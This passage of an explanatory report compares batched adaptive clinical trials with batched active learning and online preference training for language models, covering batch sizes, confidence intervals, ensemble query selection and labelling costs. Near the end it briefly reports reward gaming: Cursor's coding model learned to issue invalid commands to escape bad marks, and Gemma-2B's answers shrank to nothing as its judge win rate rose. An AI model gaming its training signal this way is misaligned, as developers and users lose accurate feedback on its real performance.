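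Designers of exploratory trials such as I-SPY 2 have more freedom, since a separate trial normally follows to confirm the result. The regulators have not fully agreed on Bayesian methods, and the draft invites comments on when they are justified.

ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". Drug companies and European industry groups objected that they would have to justify adaptive designs more fully than conventional ones, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). ICH adopted other guidelines at its meetings in June and November 2026, but by early December there was no sign that it had finalised E20.

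## Batch active learning and adaptive trials compared

Some researchers have a robot ask ten questions at once, and some doctors enrol dozens of patients before the first results arrive. Both must commit to a group of tests before seeing any results, then use those results to choose the next group. Their usual practice differs in most other ways.

| | Batch active learning | Adaptive trial |
|---|---|---|
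| What the designers choose | Which comparisons annotators see | Which treatment each patient gets, and which drugs stay in the trial |
| Cost of one answer | Cents to tens of dollars of an annotator's time | A patient's treatment and follow-up, with a risk of harm |
| Time to get an answer | Seconds or minutes, or a week under a contract | Months |
| Number of updates | About six, for a robot session or a labelling contract | A few interim analyses, though I-SPY 2 updated continually |
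| What they fix beforehand | Often only the batch size and the budget | Every rule for changing the design |
| When they stop | When the budget runs out | When a result crosses a threshold or enrolment reaches its maximum |
| What the data must show | That the finished policy behaves well | That the drug beats standard treatment |

Two of these differences explain most of the others. First, a badly chosen query wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but a patient on the worse drug may lose the chance of a cure, so trial designers care about losses during the experiment as well as the final decision. Second, developers can test a finished policy before they release it, but regulators have to rely on the trial itself as evidence, so they want its rules in writing before it starts.

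### How many updates are enough?

In Berry's bandit problem, each patient's result arrives before the next patient does. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Researchers have two treatments and must treat T patients in M batches. They see the results of a batch only when it is over, so they have M − 1 chances to react. The aim is to keep regret low:

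regret = Δ × expected number of patients who get the worse treatment

Here Δ is the difference between the treatments' average results. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, and 1,000 patients get the second, the regret is 100 missed cures.

Perchet and colleagues' policy is simple:

1. Split the first batch equally between the treatments.
2. Calculate each treatment's average result and a margin of error. If the two ranges do not overlap, give the better treatment to everyone who remains.
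3. Otherwise, split the next batch equally too, and test again.
4. If the test is still inconclusive before the last batch, give everyone in it the treatment with the higher average.

There is no point in experimenting in the last batch, because its results come too late to help anyone in the trial.

The difficulty is choosing the batch sizes without knowing Δ. Consider two batches, with t patients in the first, and ignore constant factors. If one treatment is far better, splitting the first batch costs up to about t. If the treatments are similar, t patients can't reliably reveal a difference smaller than about 1/√t, and choosing wrongly for everyone else costs up to about T/√t. A larger first batch raises the first cost and lowers the second, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal:

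t = T/√t, which gives t = T^(2/3)

For 10,000 patients, the first batch should have about 464. With three batches, the regret from all three has to be balanced, so the researchers should look at the results after about 193 patients and again after 2,683. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) applies the same principle, that no single batch should dominate the total regret, to more complicated problems.

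For M batches, the worst-case regret grows as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table works this out for 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Batches | Worst-case regret | Patients treated before each update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | no updates |
| 2 | 464 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 | 193; 2,683 |
| 4 | 136 | 136; 1,585; 5,412 |
| 5 | 116 | 116; 1,250; 4,101; 7,430 |
| No limit | 100 | after every patient |

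The first update removes 96% of the regret that updating can remove. Wrong choices add the most regret per patient when the differences between treatments are large, and even a small first batch is enough to detect those differences. Later updates help separate nearly equal treatments, where a wrong choice adds little regret per patient. The same pattern appears in the formula, which equals √T multiplied by T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). The extra exponent is 1/6 for two batches, 1/14 for three and 1/30 for four, so each further batch more than halves it.

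The sizes of the batches matter as much as their number. Trials with interim analyses usually have equal batches. With five batches of 2,000, half of the first 2,000 patients get the worse treatment even if the difference would have been obvious after 100. By the same rough calculation, the worst-case regret is about 2,000 instead of 116.

These figures illustrate a rate and do not predict the losses in a real trial. Perchet and colleagues prove that no policy with M batches can beat this rate, whatever the number of patients. But their proof that their policy achieves the rate holds only when 2^M is at most log(2T)/6, which for two batches requires more than 13 billion patients.

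Their simulations are more useful as evidence about trials of realistic size. They compared a five-batch design with UCB2, a standard bandit algorithm that updates much more often, when the treatments' average results differed by 0.1. With normally distributed results and between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, the five-batch design had lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50 batches. UCB2 generally did better outside that range. Its extra batches also make a trial much longer. In a study that checks patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment, the batched design would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches, or 28 years.

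Later theory supports using few updates. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to more than two treatments and proves that choosing the batch sizes during the experiment is essentially no better than fixing the best sizes in advance. Researchers who want the lowest possible regret for every size of difference, not only in the worst case, need more batches, on the order of log T (about nine for 10,000 patients). According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), once the number of batches exceeds some multiple of log T, even updating after every patient reduces the expected regret by at most a constant factor.

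### When the policy changes between rounds

All of these results assume that the options stay the same. A drug doesn't change between batches, but when developers train a policy on people's preferences, the policy produces the outputs that people compare, so the options change as it learns. Its early outputs may reveal little about the behaviour it should eventually learn. This is why the Pong player trained by Christiano and colleagues went wrong when they collected all the labels at the beginning.

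Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this problem for language models. They assume that each response has a set of features and that the ideal policy depends on a weighted sum of them, much as in the robot experiments. Their central quantity, coverage (C), compares how much the features vary among the ideal policy's responses with how much they vary among the responses that annotators see. If the starting model's responses rarely vary in a feature that matters, C is large and each label provides little information about that feature.

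Suppose the learned weights may start at a distance R from the ideal ones, and the developers want to reduce this error to ε. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the number of labels they need is

C/ε² if every response comes from the starting model

the larger of C × log(R/ε) and R²/ε² if each round's responses come from the latest model

With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 100,000 labels, while the second gives about 3,700, collected in about four rounds. Each round moves the model closer to the ideal policy, which makes the next round's comparisons more informative. As a result, the error can fall exponentially with the number of rounds.

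This also changes the best batch sizes. In Perchet and colleagues' five-batch design, the first batch is the smallest because its patients are treated before the researchers know which treatment is better. A label costs the same in any round, and in Kim and colleagues' theory the first batch has to be large enough to overcome poor coverage, or the improvement may not start. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. Biyik and colleagues instead suggest that robots begin with small batches, but their robots could choose questions from a wide, fixed pool of trajectories and did not depend on a policy to generate them.

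Well-chosen responses might reduce the number of rounds further. Kim and colleagues propose taking half of the responses from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed in advance to cover all the features well. In theory, two rounds are then enough.

They tested the simpler approach, with responses from the latest model only, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 32% to 40% after one round, 43% after two and 45% after three. Training three times on responses from the starting model raised it to 41%. The gains shrank with each round, but less sharply than in the bandit table. A reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment shows the value of fresh responses without the errors and delays of human annotators. With another training method, REBEL, the win rate peaked after three rounds and had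 fallen by about a point after five.

The number of updates can also grow with the number of features. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the system decides when to update based on how much information it has collected. It gathers pairs of trajectories until the determinant of a matrix, which measures how thoroughly they cover the features, has grown by a set factor. It then sends the most informative pairs to annotators, who can work in parallel. Updating each time the determinant doubles weakens the guarantee on regret by only about 41% compared with updating constantly. But the maximum number of updates is roughly proportional to the number of features, so a reward model with thousands of features could need thousands of updates before the guarantee applied. The researchers tested the method only on balancing a simulated pole, with simulated preferences.

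Far fewer rounds may be enough in practice. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the best policy appeared within five rounds on 12 of 13 tasks. With five pieces of feedback per batch, the method improved performance on only four of the 13 tasks, but with 20 it improved performance on 11. Larger batches made it easier to distinguish recurring failures from isolated ones.

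### Planning for the batches that remain

Perchet and colleagues' policy splits every experimental batch equally between two options. With 100 options, an equal split would waste most of each batch on options that already look poor. Che and Namkoong (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*, use computation to divide each batch better, taking account of how many batches are left. They ignore losses during the experiment and minimise simple regret, the difference between the best option and the one the experimenters choose at the end. This aim suits developers collecting preference data better than doctors running a cancer trial.

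Their method depends on the fact that averages over many people are approximately normally distributed, even when individual results are not. The experimenters can therefore describe their belief about each option by a mean and a variance, σ². If they assign n people to an option and individual results have variance s², then

1/σ²(after) = 1/σ²(before) + n/s²

This formula does not depend on the results, so the experimenters can calculate how much they would learn about each option before assigning anyone to it. For example, if they believe that an option succeeds about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, ten results would reduce that standard deviation only to 3.4 points, and a hundred would reduce it to 2.9.

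Che and Namkoong call their method Residual Horizon Optimization. Before each batch, a computer finds the best way to divide all the remaining people among the options, as if the division could not be changed later. The experimenters assign one batch in those proportions, update their beliefs with the results, and run the computation again. The plan tries a wide range of options when many people are left. In one example with five options, it spread people widely with ten batches remaining but concentrated on the best two with only one remaining.

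The method did best in 493 of 640 simulated settings, or 77%. In one typical setting, with ten options and batches of 100, its simple regret was 59% of that from dividing people equally. The figure was 70% for Thompson sampling, a standard method that assigns people to each option according to the probability that it is the best. The method's advantage over an equal split was smaller when results were noisier. Its simple regret was 79% of that from an equal split when results were five times as variable, and 42% when they were a fifth as variable.

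The simpler method assumes that there will be no further updates, which is false. Che and Namkoong also tried methods that planned for later updates, but these usually did worse, partly because they were harder to optimise. Under the normal approximation, the simpler method is also guaranteed to do at least as well in expectation as an equal split, which matters when there are few batches.

A team with six weekly deliveries of labels could use this method to find the best of ten candidate chatbots, and could run the planning between deliveries so that annotators don't have to wait. Choosing among thousands of possible comparisons is harder, because each answer also gives information about other comparisons. Che and Namkoong's main model starts with a separate belief about each option, and they tested it only in simulation.

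### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. The usual formulas assume that earlier results did not affect who received which treatment. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows that the intervals can contain the true value less often than that when an algorithm assigns more people to the treatment that is doing better.

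Suppose two treatments each work for half of patients. Treatment A does better in the first batch by chance, so the algorithm assigns 90 of the next 100 patients to it. In the second batch, each treatment works for half of the patients assigned to it.

| | First batch | Second batch | Both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 30 of 50 | 45 of 90 | 75 of 140 (53.6%) |
| Treatment B | 20 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 25 of 60 (41.7%) |

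The second batch adds 90 patients to A but only ten to B, so it dilutes A's good luck more than B's bad luck. The overall difference is 11.9 percentage points, compared with 10 if the second batch had been split equally. The z statistic for testing whether the treatments are equal is also higher, at 1.54 instead of 1.41, so the algorithm's allocation makes a lucky start look like stronger evidence that the treatments differ.

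Larger batches don't solve this. When one treatment is better, a large first batch almost always reveals it, so the odds of assigning each treatment later are predictable and the usual formulas work. When the treatments are equal, luck determines which one looks better, however many patients there are. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual estimate is then not normally distributed, even with unlimited patients. Treatments are rarely exactly equal, but the same problem occurs when the difference between them is small compared with the noise.

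Their remedy is to compare the treatments separately within each batch. They calculate a z value for each batch, add up the z values, and divide by the square root of the number of batches. In the example, the first batch gives z = 2 and the second gives z = 0, because both treatments succeeded half the time. The combined value is 2/√2 = 1.41, the same as with an equal split. This works because the odds for the second batch are fixed once the first is over. If the treatments are equal, the second batch's z value then has approximately the same distribution whatever those odds are.

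The method needs enough people on each treatment in every batch, so neither treatment's share can get too close to zero. Zhang and colleagues kept the chance of assigning each treatment between 10% and 90% in their main simulations, with 25 people per batch. With fewer than about 300 people in total, their method controlled false positives more reliably than a leading alternative, which weights results according to how the algorithm assigned treatments. With 500 or more, the alternative also controlled false positives properly and detected real differences slightly more often.

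Comparing treatments within batches also handles drift that affects both treatments equally. In simulations with such drift, the batch-by-batch method still controlled false positives and could be much better than the other methods at detecting real differences.

Another approach uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers look at the data. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists several recent versions for adaptive experiments. But when Zhang and colleagues tested an older bound of this type, it detected real differences much less often than methods based on the normal approximation.

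None of these corrections makes every algorithm safe. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) considers algorithms that choose each person's treatment from their characteristics, using a model of how those characteristics affect the outcome. If the model is wrong, some popular algorithms may never settle on a stable way of choosing, which can undermine the later analysis. Reward learning has the same weakness in principle, because a weighted sum of a few features only approximates what someone wants.

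### What each field can borrow

The most useful thing reward learning can borrow is a randomly sampled test set. Active learning picks comparisons between outputs that the current reward model scores about equally, so the model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its overall accuracy. Random test sets are already standard in machine learning, so their value needs little further proof. The main obstacle is cost. If a reward model is right about 90% of the time, 400 random comparisons measure its accuracy to within about three percentage points. At ten seconds each, they take 67 minutes and cost $444 if a lawyer makes them. At seven minutes each, as in the study of long chatbot responses, they take about 47 hours and cost nearly $19,000.

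A test set also goes out of date as the policy changes. A team could get a fresh one each round by reserving a fifth of the queries for random selection, as I-SPY 2 reserved a fifth of its patients for the control arm, and keeping those answers out of training. Whether this proposal is worth a fifth of the budget would depend on how much the selection rule gains on the other queries.

Claims about selection rules would be more believable if developers fixed the main comparison and the number of runs in advance. In ten independent tests of useless rules at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one rule will appear to work, and without that commitment the team could present the luckiest rule as a discovery. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026), a systematic review of health research, recommends evaluating the method of assigning treatments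 together with the method of analysis. Developers could do the same by simulating the whole procedure, from choosing queries to testing the policy, before they pay any annotators.

Stopping rules could save people's time. If Biyik and colleagues had stopped asking once the behaviour was good enough, each person would have given 130 fewer answers across the two tasks, saving about 22 minutes at ten seconds per answer. But the researchers identified those points only afterwards, and a stopping rule would have to identify them during the session. A team that checks a test set after every batch would also need stricter thresholds for stopping at early checks, as trials do. The robot studies did not test such a rule.

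Researchers have already adapted some methods from each field for the other. Zhang and colleagues' remedy builds on a technique from clinical trials, in which statisticians calculate a separate p-value for each stage and then combine them. They extended the technique to algorithms that can set the odds at any value and to any fixed number of stages, and tested it in simulations. Perchet and colleagues applied bandit theory to clinical trials. They tested their batch sizes on simulated results and on data from a past trial, but using those sizes to run a new trial is still a proposal.

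Trials could also use diverse batches. If researchers have 200 drug combinations and can test ten at a time, the ten most promising may all work in nearly the same way, so one failure would make the other nine less promising. The determinantal rule that robots use to avoid near-identical questions could spread the first ten across different mechanisms. Researchers would need a good measure of similarity between drug combinations, which is harder to define than similarity between robot trajectories. They would also have to apply the rule only when choosing which combinations enter the trial, and still assign patients to them at random.

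## Training a language model with feedback in small rounds

Under a six-week labelling contract, developers can update their model about six times. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind updated a language model far more often, after every 64 labels, and used an ensemble of 100 small neural networks to choose the queries. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the model performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. But a simulator supplied all the labels, so the result shows the benefit of small rounds only when there is no wait for people to answer.

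### Four procedures

The researchers started from Gemma 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, and used about 200,000 prompts. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. They compared four procedures:

| Procedure | When the models change | Which two responses the annotator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in | Two samples from the starting model |
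| Periodic | Every 400 batches | Two samples from the latest policy |
| Online | Every 64 labels | Two samples from the latest policy |
| Information-directed | Every 64 labels | The pair the ensemble disagrees about most |

With 64 labels per batch, the periodic procedure updates once every 25,600 labels. It would not yet have made its first update when the information-directed procedure had used its 20,000 labels.

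One round of the information-directed procedure runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the ensemble picks two responses, and the simulator chooses between them.
3. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the reward model scores them.
5. The policy learns from the highest-scoring response paired with the lowest, and from the second-highest paired with the second-lowest.

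In the last step, the better response of each pair gives the policy a positive signal, which makes similar text more likely, and the worse one gives it a negative signal. Online training of this kind often improves a model for a while and then ruins it. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every signal. For example, a constant of 0.05 would change signals of +0.30 and −0.30 to +0.35 and −0.25. This probably helps because making a bad response less likely does not determine what replaces it. Too many negative signals could push the policy towards text that no annotator has judged, and the constant keeps it closer to what it already writes.

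### How 100 networks choose a query

The 100 reward models in the ensemble share one backbone, the large part of the model that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers. Only the small networks that turn this list into a score differ. Running 100 separate reward models of this size would take far too much computation. The researchers say the small networks add well under 5% to the original nine billion parameters.

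Each member of the ensemble consists of two small networks whose outputs adjust the main score. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the labels. The second network learns to cancel out the first only on the kinds of response it was trained on, so the members agree on those and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. The backbone processes each response once, the 100 members score it, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into 12,000 predicted preferences. The system then picks the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance.

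Suppose four members give the first response a 90%, 10%, 80% and 20% chance of winning. The variance is 0.125, so the answer would help show which members are right. If all four predict 50%, the variance is zero. When the average prediction is near 50%, the information gain in bits is roughly 2.9 times the variance. For the earlier example, in which two reward models predict 90% and 10%, this approximation gives 0.46 bits, close to the exact figure of 0.53.

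In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The ensemble has to stay diverse for this to work. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a follow-up from RMIT University, used 20 members and collected 1,024 labels before relying on disagreement between members. The average disagreement was about as high late in training as early on, so the members had not all converged on the same predictions.

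Choosing pairs by variance had worked less well in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which tested the rule with an ensemble of ten small networks and batches of 32 queries. Performance improved quickly at first but later fell far behind that of double Thompson sampling, which picks two networks from the ensemble at random and compares the response each scores highest. Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 queries to reach the level that random sampling reached with 30,000.

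Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule wasted queries on responses already known to be poor, much as the food-collecting robot could waste questions on food it could not reach. In their experiment, the language model wrote 100 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best, but the language model itself never changed, so it kept producing poor candidates. In the 2026 procedure, the policy improves as it learns and should write fewer poor responses, which may be why the variance rule did better there.

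### Updating often and choosing well

The tenfold saving combines the effects of updating often and choosing queries well. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, periodic and online updating both did better than offline training but worse than the information-directed procedure, so both changes seem to matter. Other experiments better show how much each contributes.

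In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of fresh responses on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They used direct preference optimization and varied the number of training steps between updates to the model that wrote the responses. The table shows their results on a set of mathematics problems and on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's.

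| Latest model takes over | AlpacaEval win rate | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | not tested | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

On AlpacaEval, changing models every ten steps gave 95% of the benefit of changing them at every step. On mathematics, even changing them only every 100 steps made no clear difference. Waiting ten steps lost more of the benefit on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where the model scored 38.2 with offline training, 43.0 with a change every ten steps and 50.4 with a change at every step.

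Ten steps is still a short interval, since the AlpacaEval runs lasted up to 1,500 steps and so allowed up to 150 changes. The results therefore do not show that six weekly deliveries would be enough. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a fixed reward model, so they measured only the benefit of fresh responses.

Updating the reward model can also help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model as the policy moves away from the model that wrote the labelled responses. In a single run with a small summarisation model, the win rate rose from 59.7% with ordinary training to 68.6% with two rounds and 74.9% with five. But retraining too often made the results worse. The training algorithm also has to learn to predict future rewards, and its predictions were poor for a while after each change of reward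 model.

To measure the benefit of choosing queries, Singhal and colleagues compared their method with one that also updated after every batch but took two responses as they came. A reward model again supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, the results were:

| Starting model | Without choosing queries | With AERO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% after 64,000 labels | 13.6% after 6,800 |
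| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% after 38,400 labels | 40.6% after 6,600 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 10.2% after 38,400 labels | 10.7% after 16,900 |

The savings range from about twofold to ninefold, though these are single runs and the differences in win rate are small. AERO also had extra training data, because its reward model supplied labels for prompts on which the ensemble mostly agreed. To test whether choosing prompts by disagreement helped, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the simulator at random. Random selection did worse in all three pairs of runs. On Arena-Hard, however, the final eight-billion-parameter models were hard to tell apart, and the original model did about as well as some of the trained ones.

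The evidence for updating the model often is stronger than that for choosing queries. Lanchantin and colleagues found large gains from frequent updates on several tests. The benefit of choosing queries varies with the model and the test, and in some other language-model experiments random selection did just as well.

### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with their method would match one billion offline labels. They did not run either experiment. The projection comes from fitting this curve to each procedure's results:

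w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the starting model after n labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

The projection is sensitive to the ratio b₁/b₂, where b₁ belongs to the information-directed curve and b₂ to the offline one. The number of offline labels needed to match the information-directed win rate grows as the number of information-directed labels raised to the power b₁/b₂. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, this ratio must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the main comparison.

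Under the formula, enough labels will eventually bring the win rate to 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If offline training levels off below the new method's win rate, no number of offline labels will match that rate, and the saving can't be expressed as a multiple. The 1,000-fold figure is a guess about the shape of two curves, unlike the tenfold figure, which was measured in a simulator.

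### How long 313 rounds would take

At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds, and a million take 15,625. The table shows the total time if the rounds run continuously.

| Time per round | 20,000 labels | One million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 52 hours | 109 days |
| 5 hours | 65 days | 9 years |
| 1 day | 313 days | 43 years |
| 1 week | 6 years | 299 years |

A round can take ten minutes if annotators are ready when it starts. Suppose 64 people each answer one query per round in seven minutes, about as long as people took to compare long responses in the text-span study. If the machines then need three minutes to update the models and prepare new queries, 313 rounds take six and a half eight-hour days. The same 64 people would need about 46 working days to provide 200,000 labels offline. They would also be paid for about 23,300 hours, compared with 3,300 hours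 for the rounds, including waiting time.

However, a round can't end until its slowest answer arrives. If one person in each round takes 20 minutes to answer, the job takes 15 working days instead of six and a half. Small rounds finish sooner than offline collection if each round takes less than about 70 minutes of working time. If each round takes a day, they still need fewer labels than offline collection but take much longer.

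Larger batches would be the obvious compromise. A team that gets answers once a day and wants to finish in a month could collect about 670 labels per round. The DeepMind experiment does not show how much of the tenfold saving would remain, because it tested nothing between 64 and 25,600 labels. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that slightly stale responses do little harm, and the theory of drug trials with few batches suggests that the first few updates bring most of the benefit.

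Some commercial systems already compromise in this way. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites video searches and has to be ready for release every week. Its developers train it in phases, building a set of preferences at the start of each phase and reusing it until the next. This also lets them run the scoring when the search service is less busy. An AI model does the scoring, so their limit is machine time.

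The information-directed procedure generates fewer responses in total than offline training because it needs only a tenth as many labels, although it generates eight times as many responses per label. Each round uses 1,024 responses for choosing queries and another 1,024 for training the policy, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training on 200,000 labels uses 400,000 responses for the queries and about as many for the policy, or about 800,000 in total. These totals exclude the computation for training the ensemble and updating the models.

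In Singhal and colleagues' experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, one run with AERO took about 53 GPU hours and 27,300 labels, while the version that did not choose its queries took about 22 GPU hours and 64,000 labels. Each label saved therefore required about three extra seconds of GPU time, much less than a person would take to read the responses. In elapsed time, the runs lasted about 27 and 11 hours, respectively. With real annotators and ten-minute rounds, the 500 rounds in each run would take at least 83 hours, so the extra 16 hours of computation would matter less than the time spent waiting for labels.

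### What simulated annotators leave out

Delay is the simplest omission, and the table above shows roughly how large it is. Disagreement is harder to assess because the simulators do include random noise. When Dwaracherla and colleagues put the same query to their 2024 simulator twice, it gave the same answer about 62% of the time. That is less consistent than the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated 68% of their choices after three days. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists rates of agreement between people of 81% in one study of chatbot comparisons and 66% in another.

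However, the simulator's noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, while real disagreement has more structure. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons that both crowdworkers and experts labelled. The two groups often disagreed about individual comparisons but ranked the six models in the same order. In a live project, crowdworkers might label one round and experts the next. If the reward model updates after every 64 labels, some updates could then reflect the change of labellers rather than new information about what people want.

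People's standards also change over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. If annotators only became stricter, both responses in a comparison would lose points and the result would be unaffected. A change in what they value is more serious. Suppose annotators like long answers at first but grow tired of them. Offline training would average the two opinions. With small rounds, the early opinion would affect which responses people see later, and later feedback would be needed to reverse that effect. This resembles drift in adaptive trials.

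Close comparisons add to the difficulty. When people in the memory study had only slightly preferred a response, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, not much better than chance. As a policy improves, its 16 responses may become more alike, and more of the queries could be close comparisons.

A method's advantage in simulation can disappear with real people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested algorithms that infer someone's preferred writing style from their edits. Some helped when a language model simulated the person, but none clearly helped real participants. The simulated people had stronger and more consistent preferences, which made them easier to learn from.

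The DeepMind study also uses the same simulator to train and judge its models, as The Weekly Salt points out, so a policy that learned the simulator's quirks would score well. Singhal and colleagues used separate judges for some of their tests, but their training labels came from a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same query, and they leave noisy and human feedback to future work. By early December 2026, there was no sign that anyone had repeated the DeepMind experiment with human annotators.

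The nearest equivalent with real people comes from Cursor, which makes programming software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company, describes how they train Cursor's coding model on users' reactions instead of paid labels. They can release a new version about every five hours, and users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. In a test against the previous version, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

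Even with fresh data, the signal was so noisy that each update needed a large batch, drawn from billions of words and word fragments of user activity. The researchers had also been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid bad marks by issuing one when it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Jackson and colleagues compared the new model only with the old one, so they do not say how much of the improvement came from updating so often.

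## When choosing comparisons is worth the computation

A selection rule pays for itself when it reaches the same quality of result as random selection and

labels saved × price of a label > cost of the added computation

Dividing the added cost by the number of labels saved gives the break-even price. If a label costs more than that, the rule is worth using. In Singhal and colleagues' runs with a one-billion-parameter model, choosing queries took about three extra seconds of GPU time per label saved. At $3.06 per GPU hour, the break-even price is about a quarter of a cent. Almost any human label costs more, so the main question is usually whether a rule saves labels at all.

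The GPU price comes from *Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker?* (Althammer, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023), which did this accounting for search engines. The paper assumed that annotators were paid $50 an hour and made 75 judgements in that time, or 67 cents per judgement, and added the cost of computation. None of its three selection rules consistently beat random selection. The rules also made labelling more expensive, because annotators had to read down a list of search results until they found a relevant one, and they had to read further for the searches the rules chose.

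Better choices existed, since some random subsets of the training data worked as well as others twice their size, but the rules did not select them.

### Random selection in online training

Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for chatbots in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models of about two to seven billion parameters by direct preference optimization. At each step, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, an AI judge (a model that gives labels in place of a person) compared pairs of them, and the model learned from the results. The two versions of this training used the same number of labels and differed only in how they chose the pairs.

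The selection rule had two stages. It began by keeping the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from M responses y to a prompt x:

H ≈ −(1/M) × sum of log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model would write response y to prompt x. Entropy is high when the model could answer in many ways.

The rule then picked the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but it gives a response a higher implicit reward the more training has increased the policy's probability of writing it. If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, the difference between their implicit rewards is proportional to log 4.

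Oh and colleagues tested 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, with three runs of each method in most cases. Random selection had a higher average win rate than the selection rule in 17 of them. With GPT-5 as the judge, the seven-billion-parameter model's win rate against its starting version was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with the selection rule. The judge therefore rated the model trained with the selection rule no better than the starting version.

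The rule did help in one respect, by preserving general abilities that some models lost as their win rates with a judge rose. In one run, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing while its win rate with the judge rose above 70%. On prompts about harmlessness, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's average score on standard tests by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With the selection rule, the score hardly changed.

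That protection was unreliable. On a dataset of general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with either method when a different judge supplied the labels. Average losses that large occurred in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with the rule. With so few runs, a single collapse can produce a loss of that size, so the difference could be due to chance.

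A cycle of choosing, labelling and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it, or 20.2 times as long. Oh and colleagues consider this overhead hard to justify, but the extra 172 seconds would cost only about 15 cents at the GPU price above, or less than a quarter of a cent per label if each cycle labels a batch of 64 pairs. The table shows what share of the labels the rule would have to save to break even.

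| Time and pay per label | Price of a label | Saving needed if nobody waits | Saving needed if annotators wait on paid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds at $7.25 an hour | 2 cents | 10% | 90% |
| Ten seconds at $90 an hour | 25 cents | 0.9% | 90% |
| Seven minutes at $90 an hour | $10.50 | 0.02% | 29% |

If annotators can do other work during the computation, even a small saving in labels would justify it. But this rule showed no sign of saving labels, so it wouldn't be worthwhile at any label price.

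### Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality

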